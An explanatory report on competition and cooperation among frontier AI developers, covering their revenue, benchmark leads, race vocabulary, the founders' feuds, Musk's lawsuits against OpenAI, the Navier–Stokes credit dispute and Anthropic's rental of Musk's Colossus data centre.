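# Competition and Cooperation Between Leading AI Developers

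## Who is competing, and for what?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are few of them because the work costs billions of dollars. Five appear in most accounts of the race: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Several Chinese companies follow a few months behind. All of them sell similar products, and the leading American ones hire from the same small pool of researchers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that in September 2026 the heads of four of the five publicly agreed that the race should slow down, and that their companies continued to launch models afterward.

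### The companies and their leaders

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president. Both men helped found OpenAI in 2015, as did Elon Musk, according to The Indian Express. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman declared that AGI had arrived, Latent Space reported, though he has an obvious interest in customers believing this.

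Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, left in 2020 over differences about safety, and started Anthropic a year later with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff.

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, leads it and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

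Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after he left OpenAI's board. xAI's chatbot, Grok, is closely tied to his social network X. The company took the name SpaceXAI in 2026.

Meta belongs in the group largely because Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, has spent heavily to keep it there. SemiAnalysis, an AI and chip research firm, calls Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. "Open" here means open-weight, so anyone may download the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and run the model on their own machines.

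Open-weight models have since come mainly from Chinese developers. Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and MiniMax give away many of their models and charge little for the versions they host. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, an average test task in July 2026 cost $0.04 on DeepSeek's most capable system, $0.95 on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $2.75 on Anthropic's Claude Fable. American restrictions on advanced chips partly explain the low prices, because developers who are short of chips have to build models that run efficiently.

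### What they compete for

IBTimes Australia points out that none of these companies has said in a filing what "winning" would mean. A company can lead in one contest and trail in another, as Musk's does. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of posts by the research group Epoch AI, relays a forecast that no data centre will clearly outgrow his Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. Yet in September 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked his models only fourth among the laboratories.

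Revenue has grown faster than the companies planned. In October 2025 Anthropic was aiming for annual revenue of $20 billion in 2026, or $26 billion if things went very well, according to a Reuters report relayed by Inc. Russia (2025). It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The third quarter alone brought in $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to the securities filing summarised in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Most of the money appears to come from businesses. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports from the same filing that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year before. There is no equally detailed account of OpenAI's sales, which were running at $13 billion a year in August 2025, when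 Anthropic's were a little over $5 billion.

Even with those sales, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than multi-year contracts would have offered. Computing power, or "compute", means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Every developer needs it both to train new models and to serve customers with existing ones. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models had consistently exceeded the compute it could get. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold.

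Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on compute and infrastructure, with roughly half due before December 2030. At the third quarter's rate of sales, the total equals thirteen years of revenue. The payments are due whether or not the company has a better model to sell by then, which must weigh on any decision to wait.

Money on this scale has to come from investors, and the rivals own parts of one another. By late 2025 Google had put roughly $3 billion into Anthropic and had agreed to supply it with a million of its own AI chips, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Amazon, which also develops models, had invested $8 billion, and Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI. Google therefore profits from the success of Anthropic's Claude even as it loses customers to it. The Indian Express reported in 2026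 that investors had come to value Anthropic above OpenAI, and in the autumn Anthropic filed to go public.

AI developers compete for researchers, who are harder to acquire than chips. The Indian Express describes a small circle of scientists who studied under the same mentors and kept recruiting from each other's laboratories. More than 200 former Google DeepMind employees have founded companies. The workforces are small relative to revenue. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and its revenue over the past year was more than $6.6 million per employee. A few departures can therefore matter a good deal, which gives researchers who care how a company behaves some leverage over it.

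AI developers also compete for government customers. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to the US government for $1, a price that makes sense only if gaining the government as a customer is worth more than the fee. The US government also influences who may use the strongest models. Hindustan Times reports that the government's unpredictable approach to granting access has pushed some users towards Chinese alternatives.

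### How close the race is

The most convenient single measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on more than 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives the score as 173.4 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. On 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable.

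Epoch AI calculates that the best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Google's deficit of 3.6 points equals about three months of progress. The best score has risen faster than that over the past year, so the lag may be closer to two months. The measurement is also rough, because Epoch's 90% uncertainty ranges for individual models are often three to five points wide, about as wide as the gap.

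Developers do not hold first place for long. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked second of 151 models on its release day in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* now lists it 44th of 242. Google was seventh among laboratories in Artificial Analysis's September ranking, behind two Chinese companies. By early November its Gemini 4 Carbon led that firm's index, but Fable 5.2 overtook it within days, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported.

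The ranking also depends on the task. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (Hindustan Times) printed a comparison in which Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by 69.9% to 65.5% on a programming test and by 64.9% to 29.8% at controlling a simulated robot, but lost to Gemini on business workflows. Leading the index also doesn't mean a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

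There is more disagreement about how far behind the Chinese companies are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Because the lag is counted to the present day rather than to the model's release, Kimi's had grown from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The method also excludes models that closed laboratories have built but not released, so the gap between laboratories could be larger than the gap between their products.

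Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, found a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Estimates differ most for Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July. Raschka's method puts it 95 days behind. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed six months, with a minimum of four, because he expected the model to do better on benchmarks than in practical use and believed that Moonshot had trained it partly on Claude's output. His figure is a judgement rather than a calculation like Raschka's, but his objection is fair, because benchmark scores alone probably make the followers look closer than they are.

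For now, a few months' lead is worth a lot of money. Eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were open-weight in August 2026, and seven of those were Chinese. But closed providers took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025, according to the Linux Foundation. The two figures are a year apart, so the balance may have shifted, but they suggest that many customers will use a cheap model for ordinary work and pay heavily for the best one when the work is hard.

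### The vocabulary of the race

Leads are so short that a developer may lose first place by spending two extra months on safety tests. People draw opposite conclusions from this.

In a *race to the bottom*, each competitor cuts safety to keep up with the others, and all end up less safe than they want to be. For example, one company might cut its testing from eight weeks to two because a rival has announced a launch date, and the rival might do the same when it learns of the cut.

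*Race to the top* is Anthropic's name for the hopeful version of this competition, in which companies copy one another's safety practices to win staff, customers and reputation. A possible example began in September 2026, when Amodei called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies and Altman replied that OpenAI would have them too. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had announced it was admitting such evaluators in some form. It is hard to tell from outside whether reputation was the motive.

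*Unilateral restraint* means slowing down or holding back a model without assurance that rivals will do the same. OpenAI practised a mild form of it in November 2026, when it limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. The model had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox.

*Pacing* means limiting how fast AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. For instance, developers might agree to cap how much their models improve each year. They would need a way to measure that improvement, and OpenAI has suggested using how well its models predict text immediately after their initial training.

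The case for pacing rests largely on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research faster. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has spoken of systems that ["eventually build themselves"]. AI already does part of this work. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, a figure Mowshowitz discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. If AI takes over the whole process, a lead of two or three months could widen instead of vanishing, and every developer would have a stronger reason to reach that point first.

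### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about the AI race often treat three claims as obvious: that competition makes AI arrive sooner, that AI is more dangerous if it arrives sooner, and that the quarrels of a few rich men are to blame. Each could be true without the others.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. The companies were rivals throughout both periods, so rivalry alone is a weak explanation for the speedup. It began around April 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. This new technique could account for the change by itself. Competition may have made companies look harder for the technique or copy it sooner, but Epoch's data don't show whether it did.

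Competition can increase risk without speeding up development. Two companies might release the same models on the same dates as they would have without a rival, but test them less because each is afraid of falling behind. Competition could also speed up safety research along with everything else, in which case faster progress need not be more dangerous.

The leaders' characters had more room to matter early on, when a handful of people who knew each other well were deciding whether to found one laboratory or several. Since then, the companies have signed contracts that limit what any leader can do. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments, which date from the last few years, would bind Amodei's successor as tightly as they bind him. If anyone with Altman's investors and contracts would do more or less what he does, then his relations with Amodei and Musk explain very little of his behavior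 now.

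## How have the founders' friendships and quarrels shaped the industry?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each began with a falling-out, according to their founders. Musk helped start OpenAI after an argument with a founder of Google. Amodei left OpenAI and started Anthropic, and Musk, who had also left OpenAI, later started xAI. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory have no such history, which makes them useful for comparison.

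Much of what outsiders know about these events comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists exhibits that go back to 2015. The old emails are better evidence than the testimony because the people writing them did not yet know the emails would end up in court. Still, lawyers picked the emails that helped their side, and OpenAI published a selection of its own.

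### Google, DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

Musk invested in DeepMind when it was a small London company, before Google bought it in 2014. He was friends with Larry Page, one of Google's founders, and the two argued about what AI might do to people. In April 2026 Musk told a jury in Oakland that during one of these arguments he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. "The reason OpenAI exists is that Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" Musk testified, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Fortune (2026) remarked that he was attributing the company's entire history to one insult.

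Musk told this story while trying to win a lawsuit, and he also gave the jury a less personal reason. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported him saying that Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI at the time. That concern did not depend on a quarrel with Page, and Altman shared it. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

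The order of events also suggests that the insult was not the main cause of the break. Musk testified that Page stopped speaking to him only after he had recruited Ilya Sutskever, a prominent Google researcher, to OpenAI. If so, their friendship continued after the argument about human extinction and ended because of the hire.

The quarrel helps explain what kind of organisation OpenAI was. Musk told the jury that he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and had settled on an open-source nonprofit. He also brought connections, and claimed that nobody else at OpenAI could have got Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, to pick up the phone. His money mattered less than one might expect, since by OpenAI's own figures, which Fortune (2024) reported, he gave under $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million. Without him, Google's lead would still have given other people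 a reason to fund a competitor, though it might have been founded later and might have been an ordinary company from the start.

### Musk's departure in 2018

The nonprofit soon ran short of money. OpenAI says its researchers realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars' worth of compute. That July, Sutskever wrote to Musk that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, but that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. (Anthropic's spending commitments alone are now about ninety times that.) The nonprofit had raised about $135 million, so it could not afford even the amount Sutskever estimated.

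Emails that OpenAI published suggest that Musk agreed about the money but not about who should be in charge. OpenAI says he tried and failed to make it part of Tesla, his car company. Musk thought that joining Tesla was OpenAI's only hope of competing with Google, and that the odds were poor even then. He left in late February 2018. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Entrepreneur, he told the team that its probability of success was zero and that he would build a competitor inside Tesla. That December he wrote to them: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

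OpenAI released these emails to defend itself against Musk, so it had every reason to choose the ones that made him look like he wanted control. But its actions after he left are a matter of record. Musk had pressed hardest for billions, and OpenAI still sought billions without him. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. It is hard to see how anyone could have run a frontier developer on donations.

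Because of Musk's quarrel with the other founders, OpenAI became a partner of Microsoft instead of a division of Tesla. Musk resented the outcome and was left without an AI laboratory.

### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and left at the end of 2020. Anthropic says his group left over safety. In *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, a Wall Street Journal article, Hagey accepts that safety was one reason but adds many personal ones. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished the article, including her summary that the founders were also fighting over power and credit.

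The Decoder recounts some of the quarrels between Amodei and Brockman at OpenAI. An early one was about whether the company might someday sell AGI to governments, or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei found the idea completely unacceptable, but Brockman did not. Later they fought over control of the language models, and Amodei apparently tried to minimize Brockman's influence over GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei also felt he got too little recognition, and resented being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

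Noble and petty motives are hard to separate here. To someone who thinks a technology could kill a great many people, who controls it is a safety question, and a colleague who would consider selling it to several governments at once looks dangerous. Amodei may well have believed this and also been bothered by the meeting.

Quarrels like these can lead people to resign together, but that isn't enough to produce a frontier model. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, after a failed attempt to remove Altman, and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Neither company has joined the five that appear in most accounts of the race. Others, such as Aravind Srinivas, left without any famous quarrel. Srinivas worked at OpenAI for a year and then co-founded Perplexity, an AI search engine, in 2022, according to The Indian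 Express.

Amodei's group had better timing. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and did many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do, mostly because it was so much bigger than its predecessors. The people who left with him had built it and knew how to make the next one, when few others did and investors were starting to notice. Somebody with that knowledge would probably have left to start a company within a few years, since AI researchers often do. Distrust of OpenAI's leaders better explains why several of them left together and why they promised to put safety first. Many of the colleagues who stayed saw the move as a rebuke to Altman, according to a June 2026 Reuters investigation that Daily Sabah published.

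### 2023: xAI and the attempt to remove Altman

Musk announced in 2018 that he would build a competitor to OpenAI, but he didn't found xAI until 2023. He had been at odds with OpenAI's leaders for those five years, so the quarrel alone can't explain why he waited. In the meantime, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, in November 2022, and shown that a chatbot could attract millions of users. Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months.

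Musk had a personal motive too, and may have felt it more strongly once OpenAI was a success. But many companies with no grudge against Altman were starting or expanding AI programmes in the same months. The boom would have attracted plenty of rich men with access to chips, and Musk was one of the richest. He also dropped the principle over which he had broken with Google. At the trial he said that AI could be stopped from "killing us all" only if nobody seeking to profit from it controlled it, and he later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

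On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. No other frontier developer has come as close to testing what happens when its leader is removed. The board governed the nonprofit, had no duty to investors and had full legal authority to dismiss him. Sutskever, a board member, reportedly acted partly out of concern about safety.

Reuters found that the directors spoke briefly with Amodei about merging the two laboratories under his leadership. A former OpenAI executive later testified that the board considered the idea "extremely briefly". A merger would have ended the laboratories' rivalry after three years.

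After OpenAI's board removed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

The staff wanted Altman in particular, which supports the view that individuals drive the race. But money may also explain their support, since OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion and the sale was in doubt without him. Employees had reasons of both loyalty and self-interest to want him back, so we can't tell from the episode which mattered more. Whoever was chief executive, a board that wanted to slow OpenAI down would have needed the consent of several hundred engineers and of Microsoft, so a change of leader could have had only a limited effect. The failed merger with Anthropic also made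 relations between the two companies worse. News of it infuriated many OpenAI employees, and by Reuters' account their anger outlasted the crisis.

### Musk's lawsuits

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. He argued that OpenAI had taken his donations for a charity and then become a business, and he wanted $134 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations had no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They also called the suit a tactic to slow down a rival, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reported, but Musk denied this.

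Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. The nine jurors quickly and unanimously found that he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers thought the evidence for this was so substantial that she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot. The Decoder (2026) examined the verdict form and found that the jury had answered only questions about the time limit, so no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding mission. Musk wrote that anyone following the case knew that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", and that the only question was when they had done it.

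Musk said he would appeal, but that is complicated while other parts of the case are unfinished. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal analysis in Chinese, explains that his side asked the court on 19 May for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal at once. When the analysis appeared, some time after 10 August, the court had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The remaining claims are mostly about competition, with Musk and xAI accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of shutting out rivals, partly by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing anyone else. The judge has said she doubts these claims because competition in AI is so fierce. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition, and in July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

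xAI brought a separate suit that accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by way of an engineer, Xuechen Li, who had worked at xAI. A federal judge dismissed it in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to take anything, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees and did not get it. The judge ruled that the allegations had fallen short without being objectively specious, Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reported.

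Musk's main suit against OpenAI is probably the clearest example of how one founder's grievance could reshape the industry. A win for Musk could have taken an enormous sum from OpenAI and disrupted its plans to go public. So far, OpenAI has spent time and money on the litigation, and its early emails have become public.

### Altman and Amodei

The feud between Altman and Amodei has become much more public since early 2026. Hagey reports that Amodei compared Altman and Musk's legal fight to the one between Hitler and Stalin. Amodei also called Brockman's $25 million donation to a group supporting President Trump "evil". He has likened OpenAI and other competitors to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product, and people inside Anthropic call the company's brand strategy the "healthy alternative". Amodei said most of this to colleagues, and it is hard to know how much was anger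 and how much was marketing.

In February Anthropic bought Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. In one, a man asks a muscular stranger how to get six-pack abs, and the stranger starts to answer like a chatbot, then tries to sell him insoles. Altman called the campaign deceptive. Later that month Altman and Amodei stood next to each other on stage at an AI summit in India, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi encouraged the executives to join hands for a photograph. The two refused and raised their fists instead. In March, Amodei accused Altman of exploiting Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

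The two companies have also raced to the stock market. Many advisers expected OpenAI to file first, but Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June and OpenAI followed a week later. According to Reuters' sources, Altman had clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready so soon, and told her to figure it out or find bankers and lawyers who could. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic overstates its revenue by billions. Anthropic counts everything customers pay, including the share it passes on to Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what it keeps after paying Microsoft, so their revenue figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic says its method follows established accounting practice.

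Reuters calls the tension between the two men the driving force of the AI revolution. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the benchmarking company Arena, told the agency it was "all-out war" and that whenever one company releases a model, people bet that the other will soon follow. The releases do follow this pattern, but so would those of two companies whose leaders got on well and wanted the same customers. Google also trades places with both companies at the top of the rankings, though its leaders had no part in the break-up of OpenAI.

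The race to go public also has an ordinary commercial explanation. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, pointed out that whichever company listed first could set the pattern for how frontier developers report their finances. The personal rivalry is easier to see in gestures, as when two competing chief executives did not hold hands for a photograph with a prime minister, which concern for the share price alone would not explain.

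### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a "blowup". The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, by a model it had not released, that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

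A day earlier, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had announced a related result, a proof of blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Im (2026), in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*, calls the result a widely recognised milestone on the way to the full problem.

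OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company began its effort after hearing a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. OpenAI had been training a strong new model for four days and set it to work on all the open problems. About 10,000 copies of the model, working together, had a proof after 88 hours. Altman confirmed the motive, writing that there were rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and "we were curious if ours could ...".

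The rumour was wrong. Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had been racing against the rumoured result and learned of the mistake only when it contacted them to propose announcing together. The two describe their work as a private collaboration in which neither employer was officially involved.

The participants disagree about what they said in the conversations that followed. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, twice told him he wanted Alpöge removed as an author, and then threatened Buckmaster's career. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. By his account, they were discussing whether Buckmaster might be the lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and he remarked that "it would be simpler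 if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, which he called an extremely poor choice of words. Altman said everyone on his team had behaved with integrity. The calls were private, and no independent investigator has compared the two accounts.

Buckmaster says the pair put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, throughout the project. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that the two proofs differ significantly. But it also says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. In November, Im considered the mathematicians' concern about their data plausible despite OpenAI's denials, and found that current law offers researchers in their position few solutions.

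Some of this trouble would have arisen between any two companies. Bubeck wanted to let the pair use OpenAI's unreleased model to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but did not know how to handle giving it to a competitor's employee. OpenAI was also already testing a powerful new model on mathematics, so it would probably have tried the Millennium problems before long. The rivalry with Anthropic explains the hurry, and perhaps how quickly each side came to think the worst of the other. Rumours about an Anthropic chatbot had also set off the rush to release ChatGPT in 2022.

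### Musk rents his data centre to Anthropic

Musk has been as rude about Anthropic as he has about OpenAI. In February 2026 he wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization" and wondered whether any company was more hypocritical. He had also called it "misanthropic" and "evil". On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, Musk's data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk wrote the same day that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic and was "impressed", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic*.

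Both companies needed the deal. Anthropic had planned to grow about tenfold in 2026, but Amodei said in May that it was on course to grow eightyfold. Customers were complaining about outages and usage limits. Musk had merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* argued that a paying customer was worth more to him at that point than an enemy. SpaceX was also struggling to use some of its chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

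The first published terms were $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. That figure is a maximum, and the companies can reduce or cancel the deal under certain conditions, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

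*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told the securities regulator. Under the June terms, either company could give 90 days' notice to leave after the first three months. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The October terms keep the 90 days but don't let either company give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March under the other. Five months into the relationship, they had more than doubled the monthly price and made it harder to leave.

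SpaceX's accounts show that one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue, or about $5 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg has identified the customer as Anthropic. If that is right, SpaceX's largest customer was a company that Musk had called evil that same year, and he was using his spare chips to keep a direct competitor of Grok in business.

Musk says he changed his mind about Anthropic after meeting its people. That may be true, but he might not have spent a week with them if he hadn't had spare data centre capacity to fill.

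### Would other leaders have behaved differently?

Goldman (2026), a reporter for Fortune, sees the feud between Altman and Amodei as a sign that too few people hold too much power over AI. Murgia, in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, a column for the Financial Times, argues that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic led to the race. She thinks each company considers itself the right one to build powerful AI because the other is flawed, and so expects a worse outcome if it stops. A former Anthropic researcher described the motives to her in less flattering terms: "Hubris. Fear that the next guy will do it even worse."

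Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) puts character at the centre of the story, and *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises its portraits of three leaders. Amodei used to give every new employee a history of the atomic bomb, and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, pushed America to build the bomb before Germany did, and then tried to restrain its use. Altman has an unshakable belief that bigger models will keep getting better. He can sell anyone on anything, though many former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things. Hassabis expected scientists and world leaders to develop AI together in a laboratory, and to show it to the public only once they had solved the big problems. He also doubted that just making language models bigger would work.

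These three differ in character but are competing in much the same way, which suggests that character does not drive the race. VandeHei describes Hassabis as forced to sprint in a race he did not want, yet in November 2026 his company's best model was only about three months behind the leader. Hassabis preferred a slower and more scientific approach, but he works for a large public company that sells search advertising and could not ignore ChatGPT, so his preference counted for little once OpenAI had a popular product. Companies that had no part in the founding quarrels are also spending and releasing models as urgently as anyone. Zuckerberg, for example, never fell out with Altman over a nonprofit, and Moonshot's founders were not at OpenAI in 2020.

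The releases of Claude and ChatGPT are one good example on the other side. In early 2022 Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude and, by its own account, held it back to do safety research. OpenAI, with similar technology, hurried ChatGPT out in two weeks. Leaders in much the same position made opposite choices, and their characters could reasonably explain why. But the difference lasted only a few months, because Anthropic launched Claude soon after ChatGPT's popularity made the demand for chatbots clear. Anthropic also had less to lose by waiting when nobody yet knew there was a market.

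The claim that any leader in their place would do the same also assumes that people of any temperament could get the job. Investors do not give billions of dollars to people who would rather wait, and OpenAI's staff brought back a chief executive whom the board had tried to remove. Someone with very different instincts might behave differently in Altman's job but might not keep it for long. This is still pressure from investors and staff, but it affects who leads as well as how leaders act.

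The founders' quarrels seem to have had their greatest effect on the number of companies. Without them, Google and Meta would still be building frontier models, and Google's dominance would probably have provoked some competitor. OpenAI might have kept Amodei's group for longer, and Musk might have had a laboratory inside Tesla instead of a second company. There could easily be three leading American developers instead of five. The quarrels had this large effect mostly between 2015 and 2023, and a reconciliation now, such as between Altman and Amodei, would not undo it, because their companies would still have to pay for their data centres.

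Distrust may matter more when the companies make promises to each other that are hard to check than when they do business. Musk did not need to think well of Amodei to rent him a data centre. SpaceX can see each month whether Anthropic has paid, Anthropic can see whether the chips are running, and after the initial period either can leave with 90 days' notice. In September 2026 Altman and Musk both supported Amodei's call to slow down AI development. Each of them would find it much harder to see whether a competitor is training its next model more slowly, so he would have to rely partly on his judgment of the others' honesty. Amodei deeply distrusts Altman, and Musk has accused Altman in court of stealing a charity.

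## How could competition make AI better and safer?

Competition could make AI better and safer even if the leading developers distrust or dislike one another. A company that wants to beat its rivals has a reason to release useful products sooner. When several companies are about equally strong, none can easily dominate the others or the public. If researchers and customers prefer careful companies, even a company that cares only about winning has a reason to be careful and to copy its rivals' better safety methods. Amodei's idea of a race to the top relies on that preference.

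### ChatGPT and Google's response

Reuters judged in *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) that the boom in generative AI "might not have arrived so quickly" without the rivalry between the two companies. In 2022 some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant", while co-founder John Schulman was separately building a chat interface. Company officials considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told his staff to get one ready as fast as they could. ChatGPT came out on 30 November and became the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to the full Reuters story in The Indian Express.

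If OpenAI would otherwise have launched in March, the rumour brought ChatGPT's launch forward by three or four months. The rumour did not improve the technology, because OpenAI had already built the models.

The effect on Google was probably larger. Google had held back an earlier chatbot over its standards for safety and fairness, according to *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*. After ChatGPT appeared, an internal memo told one of Google's AI teams to "prioritize working on a response" (Fortune, 2023). A spokesperson said that Google was still testing its technology to make sure it was helpful and safe. Within days, on 6 February 2023, Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA, a language model Google already had (Fortune, 2023). The public got limited access in March. Reports had pointed to a May launch, but ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT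 has it cornered* cautioned that nobody outside the company knew whether Google had moved the date.

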